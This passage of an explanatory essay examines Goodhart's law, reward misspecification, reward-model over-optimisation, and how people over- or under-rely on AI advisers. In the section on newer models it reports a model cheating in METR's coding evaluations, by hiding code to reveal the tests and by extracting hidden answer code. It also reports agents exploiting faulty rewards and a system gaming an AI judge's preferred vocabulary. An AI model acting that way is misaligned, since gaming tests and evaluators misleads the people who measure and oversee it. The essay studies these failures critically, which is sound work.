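### A wider search with ordinary errors

In the earlier supplier example, the suppliers' true values and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adviser can now compare more than ten suppliers.

Let *m*ₙ be the average highest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 3.24 for 1,000 draws. The estimates have a variance of 2, with 1 from the true values and 1 from the errors, so the highest estimate averages √2 × *m*ₙ. As before, half of that estimate is real on average.

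| Options | Highest estimate | True value of the pick | Shortfall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

The wider search more than doubles the true value of the recommendation. It also more than doubles the shortfall, because of the optimizer's curse. The regret more than doubles too, because the best of 1,000 options is worth 3.24 and the adviser usually doesn't pick it. Someone who budgets on the estimate is therefore off by more with the stronger searcher, even though its recommendation is better.

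Better prediction, by contrast, reduces the shortfall. If the adviser halves the standard deviation of its errors and still compares 1,000 options, its pick is worth 2.90 and falls short of its estimate by only 0.72, which is less than the weaker predictor's shortfall with ten options.

With errors like these, more search always helps the person on average. This result depends on the errors being normally distributed and independent of the true values.

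### Goodhart's law and heavy-tailed errors

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It comes from a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Mathematicians have recently worked out conditions under which the law holds, and these depend largely on how common very large errors are. An error of ten standard deviations practically never occurs under a normal distribution. Extreme errors are also rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, but their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as errors get larger.

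For example, suppose an adviser estimates 99% of options perfectly and grossly overestimates the rest through mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point. These mistakes are so large, and vary so widely in size, that the option with the largest one always ranks first. If the list contains any mistake, the adviser's pick is therefore worth 0 on average, the same as an option chosen at random. The chance that a list of *n* options contains no mistake is 0.99ⁿ, so the pick is worth 0.99ⁿ × *m*ₙ on average.

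| Options | True value with ordinary errors | True value with rare gross mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The adviser that makes rare gross mistakes is the better of the two with ten options but useless with 1,000, because the longer list almost certainly contains a mistake. A developer who tested both advisers on short lists would choose the wrong one for long lists.

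Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. Let *V* be an option's true value and *X* the error, so that the estimate is *X* + *V*. They represent stronger search by looking only at options whose estimate is at least *t*, and then raising *t*. The average true value of these options falls back to the average of all options if three conditions hold:

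- *V* and *X* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean.
- *X* is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When two such errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it.
- Large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors. Formally, *t*ᵖ × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) approaches zero for some *p* > 1.

The third condition is plausible in some decisions. For example, a flood defence cannot save the town more than the 20 million of damage a flood would do, but a units mistake could make the estimated saving almost any size.

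Kwa and colleagues also prove that stronger search raises the true value without limit under three conditions. The true values must have no upper limit, the errors must be independent of them, and the tail of the errors must be light enough that P(*X* > *t* + 1) / P(*X* > *t*) approaches zero as *t* grows, where *X* is the error. Normal errors meet this last condition.

Independence is hard to do without. In one of the paper's examples, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Estimates for options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other estimates are exact. The errors average zero at every true value, and none of them is heavy-tailed. But a middling option with a lucky error reaches an estimate of 10 far more often than an option that is really worth 10. As the threshold rises, nearly all the options above it are middling ones, and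 their average value stops growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. With these figures it is 1, because options near the top of the middling range need the smallest errors.)

Dependence between values and errors isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that if values and errors are jointly normal and the values vary more than the errors, stronger search keeps raising the true value even when the two are correlated. The score becomes less and less useful for distinguishing better from worse among the highest-scoring options, but this doesn't lower their average true value. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur in options of low value, and optimising the score drives the true value to its minimum.

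*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a still worse case, in which the expected true value falls without limit although the errors average zero and have the same finite variance at every true value. A developer who checked only the average and typical size of an adviser's errors could not rule this out.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from such results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strongly optimising general-purpose AI plausibly leads to harm by default. They want a limit on how far developers optimise these systems, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to cause harm. They base this argument on what the theorems imply and did not measure errors in any actual system.

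Kwa and colleagues tried to measure them in two open reward models, which learn from people's preferences how to score a language model's answers during training. The scores from one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normally distributed on text written by a language model but were harder to classify on random text. The other, smaller model's scores on random text looked normally distributed. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and a stronger search might find extreme scores that sampling missed.

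### Agents trained on the wrong reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable systems do worse with a faulty objective. They trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They deliberately gave each agent the wrong reward and separately recorded how well it scored on the true one.

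The experiment covered four simulations and nine wrong rewards. In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars on a road. In the others, it set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, flew a plane in the video game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. The researchers increased the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

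| Simulation | What was wrong with the reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaced journey time | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near a merge | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Did not fall |
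| Epidemic | No political cost | Fell suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Did not fall |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaced the cost of treatment | Fell gradually |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly when the network passed a certain size. The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road, where the agent controlled cars that were trying to join. Small networks let them merge, which slowed the other traffic a little, but larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars would all travel at 25 metres per second after a merge, but 19 could travel at 30 if the last one were stopped. Stopping it would raise the average speed from 25 to 28.5, even though its passengers would never arrive.

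Pan and colleagues also varied other abilities. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the wrong reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, they gave the agent better information about infections by testing more of the population. This had no clear effect on the wrong reward and slightly lowered the true one, so better information didn't make up for the wrong objective.

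The exceptions show that a wrong reward can still lead to good results. The Riverraid agent with the shooting penalty was supposed to survive while firing as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more points. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level. In the other Riverraid case, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. A wrong reward that seems safe when capability increases in one way may therefore fail when it increases in another.

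Two of the five failures depend on whose objective counts as the true one. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward also penalized the political damage from restricting people before they could see many signs of illness. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at 1,350 dollars and a unit of insulin at 0.32 dollars, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network's treatment.

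In most of the cases checked, the wrong and true rewards were positively correlated, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents. A developer who concluded from this correlation that the reward was safe would have been wrong.

### Optimising a learned score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied errors that nobody had planted. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices between pairs of answers. They optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

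One of their two methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This has the same form as the supplier and drainage examples, with answers as the options. The true score first rose with *n* and then fell, and it closely followed the formula

gain in true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

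Here *d* measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones, while *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reaching that distance takes very many answers, since *d* is 1.2 for 10 answers, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The other method, reinforcement learning, also made the true score rise and then fall, but its formula has *β* log *d* in place of *βd*.

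Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. So in this setting they could predict where optimisation would turn harmful, which Maier and colleagues say is impossible in general. But to fit the formula they had to measure the true objective repeatedly, which someone asking for advice usually can't do.

In the same experiment, increasing the reward model's size or its training data led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. This fits the calculation for normal errors, where better prediction reduced the shortfall.

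Making the language model itself larger had little effect on over-optimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its predicted and true scores was almost the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence for a trend.

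If errors were normally distributed and independent of the true values, the true score would keep rising instead of eventually falling. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reward models fail on answers unlike those they learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores, and they also think the most likely explanation is that errors and true values are related.

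*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar results for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which is further evidence that greater capability can reduce over-optimisation.

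All these experiments used models that are now old, and the "true" objective in Gao and colleagues' work was itself a model. A larger reward model imitated that model more accurately, but if the "true" objective had repeated the hospital algorithm's mistake of measuring patients' costs instead of their health, more accurate imitation would not have helped the patients.

### Evidence from newer models

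The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do, had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated so often. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In this test of more than 100 coding tasks, the time horizon depended on how METR (2026) scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
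|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives a figure of 11.3 hours and puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

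METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. This fits the view that stronger models exploit faulty scoring more, but it doesn't show that capability is the cause. The models also differ in training, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often they cheat.

The case also shows that a model could understand the instructions and still cheat, because when a task forbade a strategy, the instructions were right but the scoring was wrong. In Yang's medical experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of four agents that never chose the faulty analysis. Skill at analysing data correctly evidently doesn't stop a model from exploiting a flawed test.

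Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of stronger models are systematic or random. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on tasks that included science questions, coding and questions about safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. The share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

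For tasks with clear right answers, like the ones tested, these results might suggest that a strong adviser is more likely to give erratic advice than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of these tasks had a meaningfully wrong objective. Where the objective is badly specified, they instead expect better models to make fewer random errors and follow their training objective more closely, so the remaining error would come mostly from the difference between that objective and what people intended.

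Suppose two advisers estimate the cost of a project in millions, and the records they use leave out 3 million of it.

| Adviser | Squared error from the records | Squared random error | Total | Share from the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36% |
| Stronger | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% |

The stronger adviser is more accurate, but the faulty records mislead it exactly as much as they mislead the weaker one. A specification error can therefore come to cause most of an adviser's error without growing. Asking several times and averaging the answers would help the weaker adviser more. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

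*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models generally progress from simple tricks, such as writing longer answers, to manipulating the systems that evaluate them. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because training reduces complicated human wishes to a simple score, and a more capable model is better at finding what the score leaves out.

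Serious errors can occur even without a powerful optimiser. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings, with another AI model judging the explanations. A change to the system's prompt, without any retraining, raised the explanations' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had only adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi concludes that the harm depends on whether an optimiser can reach the options that the score overvalues, and a small change may be enough to reach one.

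*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews published evidence on how various risks change with model size. It lists Pan and colleagues' results as evidence that the exploitation of faulty rewards gets worse as models grow. It lists the larger reward models as evidence that the problem gets better, along with a 6.9-billion-parameter model that over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. Most of the comparisons in the review cover only two to five model sizes from one family. Canale's own experiments, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, measured other risks.

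Some evidence also suggests that understanding improves with capability. Two of the strongest models coped with Hwang, Cho and colleagues' faulty simulator far better than the rest, and newer models dealt with Zhang and Coston's distorted child-welfare records more often than older ones. But both experiments used errors that careful reasoning could reveal. The household's adviser can't work out how much money the household wants in reserve by reasoning more carefully about renovations, though it can ask.

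### From trained agents to advice

The agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment adjusted their behaviour over many rounds to increase a wrong reward, and nobody approved each action. The model in METR's tests also acted by itself. None of these experiments let a person reject the model's choice, as someone who receives a recommendation can. Best-of-*n* sampling is closer to ordinary advice, because an adviser uses it when it drafts 20 plans and recommends the one with the highest score.

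Being able to reject advice helps most when errors are large and easy to recognise. The adviser that makes gross mistakes in 1% of its estimates gives recommendations worth 0.92 on average when it chooses from 100 options. If the person spots each mistake and asks for the next option on the list, the final choice is worth about 2.50. With 1,000 options, she would have to reject ten recommendations on average before reaching a sound one, but that one would be worth about 3.24, so a wide search becomes an advantage again.

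The same check does little against ordinary errors, because nothing about the recommended option looks wrong. The person has to guard against those errors by shrinking the estimate for that option before comparing the option with one she already knows well.

Whether a person rejects a flawed plan also depends on how much of it they see. A traffic engineer who read that the plan was to stop cars on the slip road would refuse it. If she saw only that average speed would rise from 25 to 28.5, she might accept it.

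Language models also carry errors from their own training into the advice they give. If a reward model scored long or confident answers too highly, the adviser may give such answers whatever the question. Rejecting one recommendation doesn't correct this, because the next one comes from the same model.

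## Does a more capable adviser make specification errors harder to see?

A person can reject bad advice only if she notices that something is wrong with it. A more capable adviser may make errors harder to notice, because it makes fewer obvious mistakes and gives her less reason to check. If she asks a second adviser of similar quality, it may make the same mistake. Even a perfect forecast can mislead her, because it doesn't include the conditions under which it holds.

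### When the obvious mistakes disappear

Suppose someone asks for advice 100 times. She notices 90% of the obvious mistakes in the advice, such as a total that doesn't add up, but only 20% of the subtle ones, such as an omitted cost.

| Adviser | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Noticed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Stronger | 1 | 4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

She notices two-thirds of the weaker adviser's mistakes but only a third of the stronger one's. She still misses fewer mistakes in total with the stronger adviser, so errors that are harder to see don't necessarily do more harm. They may do more if the adviser's good record leads her to stop checking, or to trust it with larger decisions.

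Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024) that early language models often avoided questions. Larger models with more training in following instructions avoided fewer, but much more often gave answers that looked sensible and were wrong. Human checkers frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions.

Those models are now old. The researchers later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer ones, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which still attempted tasks beyond their ability. They describe these examples as anecdotal, so the examples can't show how common the problem was. Developers have since replaced those models too.

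An optimisation program can run without an error message and still formulate the problem wrongly. When DeepSeek-V3.2 used error messages to repair its programs for Lian and colleagues' retail problems, nearly all of the programs ran but few became correct. Nearly all the remaining mistakes were therefore in how the problem was formulated, and they triggered no error message. This resulted from a repair step rather than a more capable model, but a model that improved faster at coding than at formulating problems would probably have the same effect.

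### When people stop checking

Checking takes effort, so it makes sense to do less of it when the adviser is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this choice mathematically. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good enough to hire. An AI tool gives her a signal *s* between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good candidates and low for bad ones. She can follow the tool or spend effort *C* to find out the truth. If a wrong decision means a loss of 1, measured in the same units as *C*, she should check whenever the chance that the tool is wrong about this candidate is greater than *C*.

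The signal has density *a* × *s*ᵃ⁻¹ for good candidates and *a* × (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹ for bad ones, where a higher *a* means a more precise tool. Suppose half the candidates are good. The tool alone is then right with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵃ. The recruiter follows it if *s* is below a threshold *θ* or above 1 − *θ*, and she ends up with a share *θ*ᵃ of wrong decisions. For *a* > 1, the threshold satisfies

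(*θ* / (1 − *θ*))ᵃ⁻¹ = *C* / (1 − *C*).

The table shows the results when checking costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision.

| *a* | Accuracy of the tool alone | Candidates she checks | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 5% | 0.4% |

Replacing the 75% tool with the 87.5% tool halves the tool's mistakes but raises the recruiter's error rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. She isn't being careless, since her mistakes and checking effort together fall from the equivalent of 9 wrong decisions per 100 candidates to 5.6. But the effort she saves doesn't help a good candidate she wrongly rejects.

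The calculation assumes that checking always reveals the truth and that she can tell from a weak signal when the tool is likely to be wrong. Specification errors often occur without a weak signal. The hospital algorithm could give a clearly low score to a very sick patient whose care had cost little, so a doctor who reviewed only borderline scores would miss that patient.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelance platform, who each reviewed 44 job applications. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters had to select candidates on that ability alone and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

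He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told them how accurate their tool was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The table covers the other 32 applications and excludes the 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The confidence score runs from 1 to 10 and rewards recruiters for being sure when they are right. The figures for the three tools are estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters.

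| Assistance | Correct decisions | Confidence score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% tool | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% tool | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Near-perfect tool | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The recruiters with the 85% tool clearly spent less time than those with the 75% tool, but the evidence that they made worse decisions is much weaker. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52), and the difference in the confidence score is borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

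The economist's result has become a popular warning about over-reliance, but the figures are also evidence of under-reliance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, observes that recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Instead, they overruled it often enough to lower their accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. He also quotes a summary from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the better tool made worse decisions than those with no AI. According to the estimates, their decisions were slightly better.

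Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions gave the two tools different percentages, but also said that one had made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so nobody can tell which difference affected the recruiters. He is more confident about the difference in time.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more direct test of whether doctors notice errors, a trial run at several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly gave them either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of participants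 consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

So training in AI and the freedom to ignore its advice did not fully protect these doctors. But the trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad suggestions with the loss of good ones. It also didn't vary how often the adviser was right, so it can't show whether a better record reduces checking.

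The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that came closer to this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
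| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the early suggestions were reliable for every radiologist, so the experiment can't show how much that early reliability contributed to the drop in accuracy.

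Doctors may rely on AI less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, but they don't show that the doctors would have caught an error, because the researchers did not plant any.

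### When a second adviser agrees

A person who doubts one adviser can ask another. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, agreement between them is strong evidence that the advice is right, but language models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. On the larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

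Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probability each model gives to every answer.

A model that checks other models can miss errors it shares with them. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the rest, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

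Some of the agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is much more tempting than the others, even unrelated models will often choose it, so chance is a low baseline. But the cause makes little difference to someone seeking a second opinion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a person who didn't know the law couldn't tell which one.

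Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied newer models in the role of judges that choose the better of two answers. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much statistical information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. The researchers' main group had ten judges, made up of five small models with two prompts each. With a correlation of about 0.21, they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 on one test, so they were worth only 1.4.

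We can use these correlations to estimate how often a second judge would repeat the first one's mistake. If both judges have an error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the probability is *e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*).

| Judges | Error rate | Correlation | Second judge repeats a mistake | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 34% | 0.20 | 47% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 8% | 0.56 | 60% | 5% |

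A second opinion from another leading model would therefore expose only about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 53% for the small models. But the person would accept a shared mistake much less often with the leading models, because they make so few mistakes overall.

The higher correlation may partly reflect errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of the pairs, and each judge independently makes mistakes on 4%. When the key is wrong, two judges who are both right will both be marked wrong, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by changing up to 10% of them, and the correlation hardly changed. But they report that test for the group of small models, whose own mistakes greatly outnumber any errors in the key, so it is weak evidence about the most accurate judges.

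Adding weaker models brings in more independent evidence but doesn't always make the majority vote more accurate. On the same test, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of 11 stronger and weaker models. On a second test, about safety, the mixed group did better, scoring 71.3% to the leading models' 68.0%. The leading models' majority vote was less accurate on that test than its members' average.

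Using a different kind of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model made specifically for judging. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. One possible reason is that the human graders followed conventions that nobody had written into the instructions. In that case, the models would have agreed because they all received the same incomplete specification.

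For specification errors, shared inputs matter more than similarity between the models. If the flood town gives two advisers the same mistaken probability of 0.05, both will recommend doing nothing, however different they are. A second opinion can expose such an error only if the second adviser has other information or questions what it was given.

### What a forecast leaves out

A doctor uses a program that predicts how long cancer patients will live, and it predicts two months for her patient. If the program was trained on patients who had received very little treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If it was trained on patients who had received the heaviest treatment available, heavy treatment would probably only add suffering, and palliative care would be the better choice. The forecast is the same in both cases and may be equally accurate.

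In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce a mathematical model of what a user learns from a forecast. The user hasn't seen the program's data, but she starts with beliefs about the patients in it, the treatment they received and how well that treatment works. In the first step, she uses Bayes' rule to adjust all these beliefs to fit the forecast. In the second, she uses the adjusted beliefs to estimate what each treatment would do for her patient, and chooses one.

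A surprising forecast can change the doctor's mind in more than one way. Suppose she expected treated patients to live 6 to 12 months and believed that everyone in the data had received treatment. A forecast of two months could mean that some of them had gone untreated, which leaves her a reason to treat the patient, or that the treatment works less well than she thought, which weakens that reason.

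In the researchers' simulation, survival in months is

12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose + random variation.

Each unit of the drug adds one month of life. A patient with a weight of 80 would live 4 months on average without treatment. Past patients of that weight received an average of 12 units, so the forecast for a new one is 4 + 12 = 16 months. The user must choose between 10 and 20 units. The higher dose would add 10 months, and she gives it if she expects it to add more than 5.

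If the user trusts the forecast completely, knows the figure of 4 months and is certain about the past dose, she attributes the other 12 months to the drug and divides them by the dose she believes past patients received.

| Past dose she believes in | Effect per unit she infers | Expected gain from the higher dose | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 months | 20 months | 20 units |
| 12 (correct) | 1.0 month | 10 months | 20 units |
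| 20 | 0.6 months | 6 months | 20 units |
| 30 | 0.4 months | 4 months | 10 units |

In the last row, she gives the lower dose and the patient lives an average of 14 months instead of 24. Without the forecast, she would have relied on her original belief about the drug, which was correct, and given the higher dose. The forecast was accurate and she reasoned correctly from it, but because of one false belief about the program's data, her patient lives an average of 10 months less than if she had received no advice. Nyberg and colleagues get the same kind of result in their full simulation, where the user is uncertain about all these quantities.

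The same forecast can also correct a mistake. If she knows the past dose but thinks the drug adds only 0.3 months per unit, she will choose the lower dose without the forecast. With it, she infers the true effect and makes the right choice. The full simulation confirms this too.

Better prediction doesn't remove the danger, because the more accurate a rational user knows a forecast to be, the more it changes her beliefs about the drug. An unreliable forecast would have left her close to her original view, so a poor program would have done less harm to the patient in the last row.

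How often this happens in practice is unknown. Nyberg and colleagues used artificial data, simple linear relationships and one forecast per user, and they assumed that users apply Bayes' rule exactly, which real doctors don't. In the simplified example, the user's choice changes only if she believes past patients received more than twice their actual dose. In the full simulation, a false belief about the average of the random variation in survival affected decisions only when it was very extreme. But when the prediction program had the wrong mathematical form, moderately wrong beliefs about patients' characteristics were enough to cause harm.

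### Whether stating the assumptions helps

Stating that past patients of this weight received an average of 12 units would have saved the patient in that example. For this reason, Nyberg and colleagues recommend full documentation and training for users. Unlike a bare score, a capable language model can state its assumptions alongside its advice and explain them when asked.

Stating assumptions clearly could also make advice easier to check. Suppose clear assumptions halve the effort of checking the 87.5% tool in Dell'Acqua's model. The recruiter then checks 53% of candidates instead of 41%, and her wrong decisions fall from 1.6% to 0.6%. The pneumonia case is a real example of this benefit, because doctors recognised the dangerous rule about asthma once they could read it.

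A recent trial shows that extra information can help people reason better when some of the advice they receive is flawed. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

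These cues showed the physicians which recommendations to doubt, but not the assumptions behind those recommendations. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had a good chance of spotting them. But a mistake that all the models shared could receive a green light, which would make it more convincing.

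Other evidence suggests that changing how a system presents its advice may not be enough to protect users from its errors. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested a system that supports clinicians before they reach a decision. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. The researchers compare this to the effect of "black box" systems, which don't show their reasoning. Clinicians felt somewhat more confident with the system switched on, although the difference was borderline, and their confidence did not match the system's accuracy.

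An adviser can state only the assumptions it has identified. When given no hint, most of the models that Zhang and Coston tested treated the child-welfare records as if they showed what happens to children who receive no help. If those models had listed their assumptions, they would probably have left this one out.

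## Do AI advisers notice when a question rests on a false premise?

An adviser that points out a specification error gives the person a chance to correct it before acting. For example, when the flood town's council asks which contractor would build a wall most cheaply, an adviser could compare the bids and add that sandbags might cost less.

Premise critique means detecting a flaw in a question and pointing it out, instead of answering as though the question were sound. An adviser may be able to find a flaw when told to look for one, yet fail to mention it unasked. A council that doesn't suspect a mistake is unlikely to request a check, so it depends on the adviser to speak up.

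### Finding a flaw and raising it unasked

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured both abilities with a benchmark called PCBench. They started from maths problems at three levels of difficulty and introduced four types of error:

- A new statement contradicts an existing one. A library has 10% of its books in German, and a later sentence puts the share at 20%.
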